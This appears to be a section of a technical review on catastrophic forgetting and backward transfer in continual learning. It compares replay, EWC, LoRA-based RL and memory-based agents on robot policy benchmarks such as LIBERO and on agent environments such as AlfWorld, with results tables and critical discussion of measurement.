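How well a protective method seems to work can also depend on how strictly outputs are tested. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), a study of code tasks with a Mistral model, plain SFT cut accuracy on old tasks from 100% to 5.4%, while replay kept it at 97.8%. On separate test sets that required a strict response format, the final scores were 3.7% with plain SFT and 74.0% with replay. Replay still helped greatly, but it preserved less than the first result suggests.

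### Robot policies

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually take a model pretrained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two such models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, on simulated manipulation tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, whose suites each contain ten tasks in a fixed order. The models learned by imitating demonstrations and replayed 1,000 stored samples per task, about a fifth of the data. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) repeated the Pi0 experiment in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*.

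Both studies measure negative backward transfer, the average loss in performance over all later stages of training. The table reverses the sign, so positive numbers are gains in percentage points.

| Model, trained with replay | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0, Liu and colleagues | −1.9 ± 1.9 | +1.1 ± 3.4 | +0.5 ± 1.0 | +6.8 ± 1.8 |
| Pi0, Ruiz and colleagues | −2.6 | +0.5 | +1.7 | +3.6 |
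| GR00T N1.5 | −0.7 ± 0.9 | −1.9 ± 1.3 | −2.3 ± 1.7 | −5.9 ± 3.5 |
| BC-Transformer, small and not pretrained | −29.9 ± 9.6 | −13.2 ± 12.0 | −35.6 ± 4.2 | −19.2 ± 1.9 |

Pi0's gain on LIBERO-10 is the only one well outside the noise, and the repetition supports its direction. Liu and colleagues also describe positive backward transfer in GR00T, but their table shows slight forgetting in every suite. The models may differ because Pi0 had more left to learn. Its average success rate on LIBERO-10, the suite with the most varied scenes, was 56%, compared with 82% for GR00T.

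Replay continues to train the model on data from earlier tasks, so Pi0's gain on those tasks does not show that training on the later ones helped. In the replication, stored samples made up half of every batch. Neither study included a control model trained for as long on the stored samples alone.

Another comparison in the same work suggests that BWT is a poor indicator of how much pretraining helps. Across three suites, Pi0 trained from scratch had a BWT of +3.9 points and a success rate of 66%, while the fully pretrained version had +3.2 points and 86%. A version pretrained only on images and text had the highest success rate, 90%, but a slightly negative BWT. The sizes of the gains are also uncertain. The pretrained Pi0 gained 9.7 points on the Goal suite in this comparison but 0.5 in the main one, possibly because the checkpoints differed.

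The stability also depended on testing in familiar scenes. Ruiz and colleagues retested the same checkpoints after changing the lighting, camera angle, object layout, wording of instructions and other conditions. Success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 40 points on Spatial, 48 on Object, 42 on Goal and 16 on LIBERO-10, often reaching almost zero after one or two more tasks. Robots could sometimes perform a newly learned task in altered scenes, but later training removed this ability, and the usual test did not detect the loss.

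### Reinforcement learning without replay

*Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because its main method keeps no data from earlier tasks. The team trained OpenVLA-OFT, a robot model with 7 billion weights, on LIBERO tasks in sequence, using GRPO and a LoRA adapter. The table gives final success, then BWT in points (again with the sign reversed), for plain sequential training and some alternatives that use the same RL method.

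| Training | Spatial | Object | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 81.2% / −0.3 | 93.2% / −1.0 | 89.8% / +2.4 |
| EWC | 66.1% / −0.7 | 82.6% / −0.1 | 86.6% / −0.8 |
| Replay of expert demonstrations | 80.2% / −0.6 | 88.8% / −4.5 | 88.8% / +0.2 |
| SLCA, separate learning rates by layer | 69.9% / +0.6 | 84.1% / +1.6 | 86.9% / +1.3 |
| Joint training | 85.8% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

The +2.4 on the long-horizon tasks has a standard error of 1.0 over three seeds. Later training used no earlier data, so if the gain is real, the later tasks produced it. That gain is also the largest of many results, most of which are close to zero. Three other task orders on the Spatial suite gave −1.4, −1.6 and +0.3, and tests with other models and simulators stayed within about a point of zero. SLCA had positive BWT in all three suites, but its final success was lower than plain training's each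 time.

Success on held-out tasks rose more clearly, by 5.6 points on Spatial, 5.8 on Object and 3.3 on long-horizon tasks relative to the original model. This is good evidence that sequential training can improve abilities the model already had, but it is not backward transfer in the strict sense, because the held-out tasks were never part of the training sequence.

### What pretraining changes

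A pretrained model forgets little largely because it has less to change. On the long-horizon tasks, Hu and colleagues started from a model that already succeeded 83% of the time, and training added less than seven percentage points. The model already had features for recognising objects and moving the arm, so it could reuse them for each new task with small adjustments. This also leaves little room for later tasks to improve performance on earlier ones.

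Hu and colleagues removed parts of the recipe on the Spatial suite. Forgetting rose from 0.3 points to 78.7 when they replaced RL with SFT, and to 40.9 when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. A network with 12 million weights forgot only 11.4 points by this measure, but its final success rate was 13%, almost 54 points below where it started. Its measured forgetting was low because it had lost its original skills so early that most tasks had a low baseline.

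The result without LoRA contrasts with Lai and colleagues' finding that training all the weights with RL caused little forgetting. RL alone may therefore be enough to limit forgetting in some question-answering tasks but not in robot control.

A LoRA adapter with rank 512 changed the weights in about as many independent directions per layer as full training did (303 against 325 on average), yet forgetting was only 0.6 points, so the low rank of LoRA's updates does not explain why it protects earlier tasks. The total size of the adapter's changes, measured by the nuclear norm, was about a tenth of that in full training, and the changes were spread more evenly across layers. Hu and colleagues suspect that full training overwrote earlier knowledge through very high-rank changes to a subset of layers.

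Hu and colleagues also argue that model size itself helps, because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular. They measured how strongly the new task's gradient pointed in directions important to the pretraining tasks, and got 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. Each score is scaled by that model's own most important weight, so the two are only roughly comparable. If they are right, new training should do little to either harm or improve earlier tasks, because a gradient perpendicular to an earlier task's gradient can do neither.

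Pretraining also seems to make lost skills easier to recover. Liu and colleagues let Pi0 forget by storing only ten samples per task, then retrained it on a forgotten task. It regained its earlier peak in 6–11% of the original training steps, while the small BC-Transformer took 33–187%. These percentages exaggerate the saving if the original training reached its peak long before it ended. Still, the difference between the models suggests that Pi0 had kept much of what the task required.

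Ruiz and colleagues looked for the missing knowledge directly by training linear readouts to predict an object's position from the model's internal features. A readout trained in familiar scenes failed badly in altered ones, but one trained in the altered scenes recovered much of the information. The features still contained the object's approximate position, but in a form that the old readout could not use. This could explain both the sudden failures and the fast relearning, although it does not prove that the robot's action layers could use the information.

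### Agents that learn by adding to a memory

Some agents keep their model's weights fixed and store records of past tasks in an external memory. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves relevant records and puts them in the model's prompt. Later experience can then improve performance on an earlier task by adding a better example or a clearer rule to the memory, but it can also reduce performance if the agent starts to retrieve records that don't fit that task.

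In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this across ten environments, including household tasks, online shopping, database queries and web browsing. They added one environment's records to memory, tested the agent on that environment, and tested it there again after adding the records from all the others. Their BWT is the relative change between the two scores, so a rise from 40% to 44% counts as +10%.

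One of their tables reports results for Synapse, an existing method that retrieves whole records of past attempts, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. On AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, it succeeded on 65 of 134 test tasks (48.51%) after AlfWorld's own records were added. This rose to 68 (50.75%) after the next environment, ScienceWorld, which involves similar step-by-step work in a simulated laboratory. It then fell as low as 54 (40.30%) and ended at 60 (44.78%), giving AlfWorld a final BWT of −7.7%. Random variation in the model's answers could easily produce the early improvement of three tasks.

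The next table gives average BWT for four memory methods. ExpeL and AutoSkill extract general lessons or skills from past attempts. LifeMem, Qiu and colleagues' own method, groups attempts that follow a similar workflow and writes a short skill description for each group.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse | −7.0% | −0.6% | −2.2% |
| ExpeL | +3.1% | −0.3% | −1.2% |
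| AutoSkill | −8.5% | −9.1% | −6.2% |
| LifeMem | +5.7% | +3.1% | +6.7% |

LifeMem is the only method with a positive average for all three models and has the highest average final performance. This is plausible given its design, which retrieves full examples only from the current environment, protecting them from later additions, while its skill descriptions can draw on other environments. Networks that share weights for common parts of tasks and separate the rest make a similar division.

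The individual gains are less reliable than the averages. LifeMem's largest gain, +16% on web browsing with Qwen3-32B, is a rise from 25 to 29 successes out of 48, and the results have no error bars. The order of the environments also favoured transfer, because related ones came one after another. When Qiu and colleagues shuffled the stream completely, LifeMem's final performance with GPT-4o-mini fell from 44.1% to 39.6%, almost the same as that of Synapse and ExpeL.

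Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, define BWT over single questions and memory states:

BWT(t) = average over τ of [ Acc(x_τ; M_{τ+t}) − Acc(x_τ; M_τ) ]

Here x_τ is the question at step τ, M_τ is the agent's memory when it first answers, and M_{τ+t} is its memory after t more updates. Acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first update stores the feedback on x_τ itself, so the baseline is measured before the agent has learned from the question, whereas ordinary BWT uses a baseline measured after training on the task. If an agent gets a question wrong, stores the correction and then answers it correctly, BWT rises even if the agent learned nothing from later questions.

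BWT(1) isolates this effect because only one update has happened. Subtracting it from BWT(t) would give a better estimate of what later questions contribute. Dong and colleagues found that BWT(1) was often below five points and sometimes negative, which is surprisingly low given that the question's feedback has just entered the memory.

Over longer horizons, gains mostly fluctuated or shrank, and forgetting generally increased. When a method kept only recent examples, its gain could fall below zero once the old question left its window. Retrieving similar examples gave more stable gains, but they often stayed near zero. G-Memory, which organises experience in a graph, sometimes had larger gains, but they did not grow steadily with more experience.

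Higher scores during learning did not guarantee more general knowledge. Dong and colleagues tested four memory methods with Qwen3-8B on AlfWorld. The best method raised success during the sequence from 52.9% to 79.3%, but all four did worse than the model without memory on held-out tasks.

### Penalties, replay and constraints at this scale

Researchers still test weight penalties on large models, mostly as baselines, and the results are poor. Liu and colleagues found that EWC reduced Pi0's forgetting from 70 to 61 points on Object and from 56 to 54 on LIBERO-10, but made almost no difference with GR00T. Hu and colleagues found that plain training caused almost no forgetting, so EWC had almost nothing to prevent and only slowed learning. But they tried only penalty strengths within one order of magnitude of the original paper's values. Van de Ven found that the best strength can vary by more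 than that depending on how the Fisher information is computed, so a better-tuned penalty might do less harm.

Replay has much stronger support for supervised training. It reduced Pi0's forgetting on Object from 70 points to about zero, and it kept most of the old code skills in the Mistral study. Chen and colleagues also judge it competitive for continued pretraining, even with the extra storage it needs, but their comparison is qualitative. However, when Lai and colleagues used replay for a quarter of a smaller model's training data, SFT's forgetting fell from 4.4 to 2.8 points, but average accuracy also fell slightly, from 70.5% to 69.9%. RL without replay forgot 0.4 points and reached 74.4%.

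*Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (Zhou, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tests world models, which predict what a robot will see and feel after an action. It compares replay, EWC and PackNet with a modular design that adds components for each task. The modular model balanced reuse and forgetting best, but no method fully solved the problem.

None of these comparisons includes a method with one-sided constraints. Lai and colleagues define the goal of sequential training as lowering the new task's loss without raising any earlier task's loss, which is GEM's original constraint, but none of the methods they test enforces it. The closest method at this scale is SABER-P's gradient test for selecting earlier prompts.

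Memory is one likely reason. A gradient for 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and GEM needs one for every earlier task. But the adapter that Hu and colleagues trained has only about 100 million weights, so each gradient would take about 0.2 gigabytes. Running GEM on an adapter, with and without its margin, would be feasible for a short sequence of tasks.
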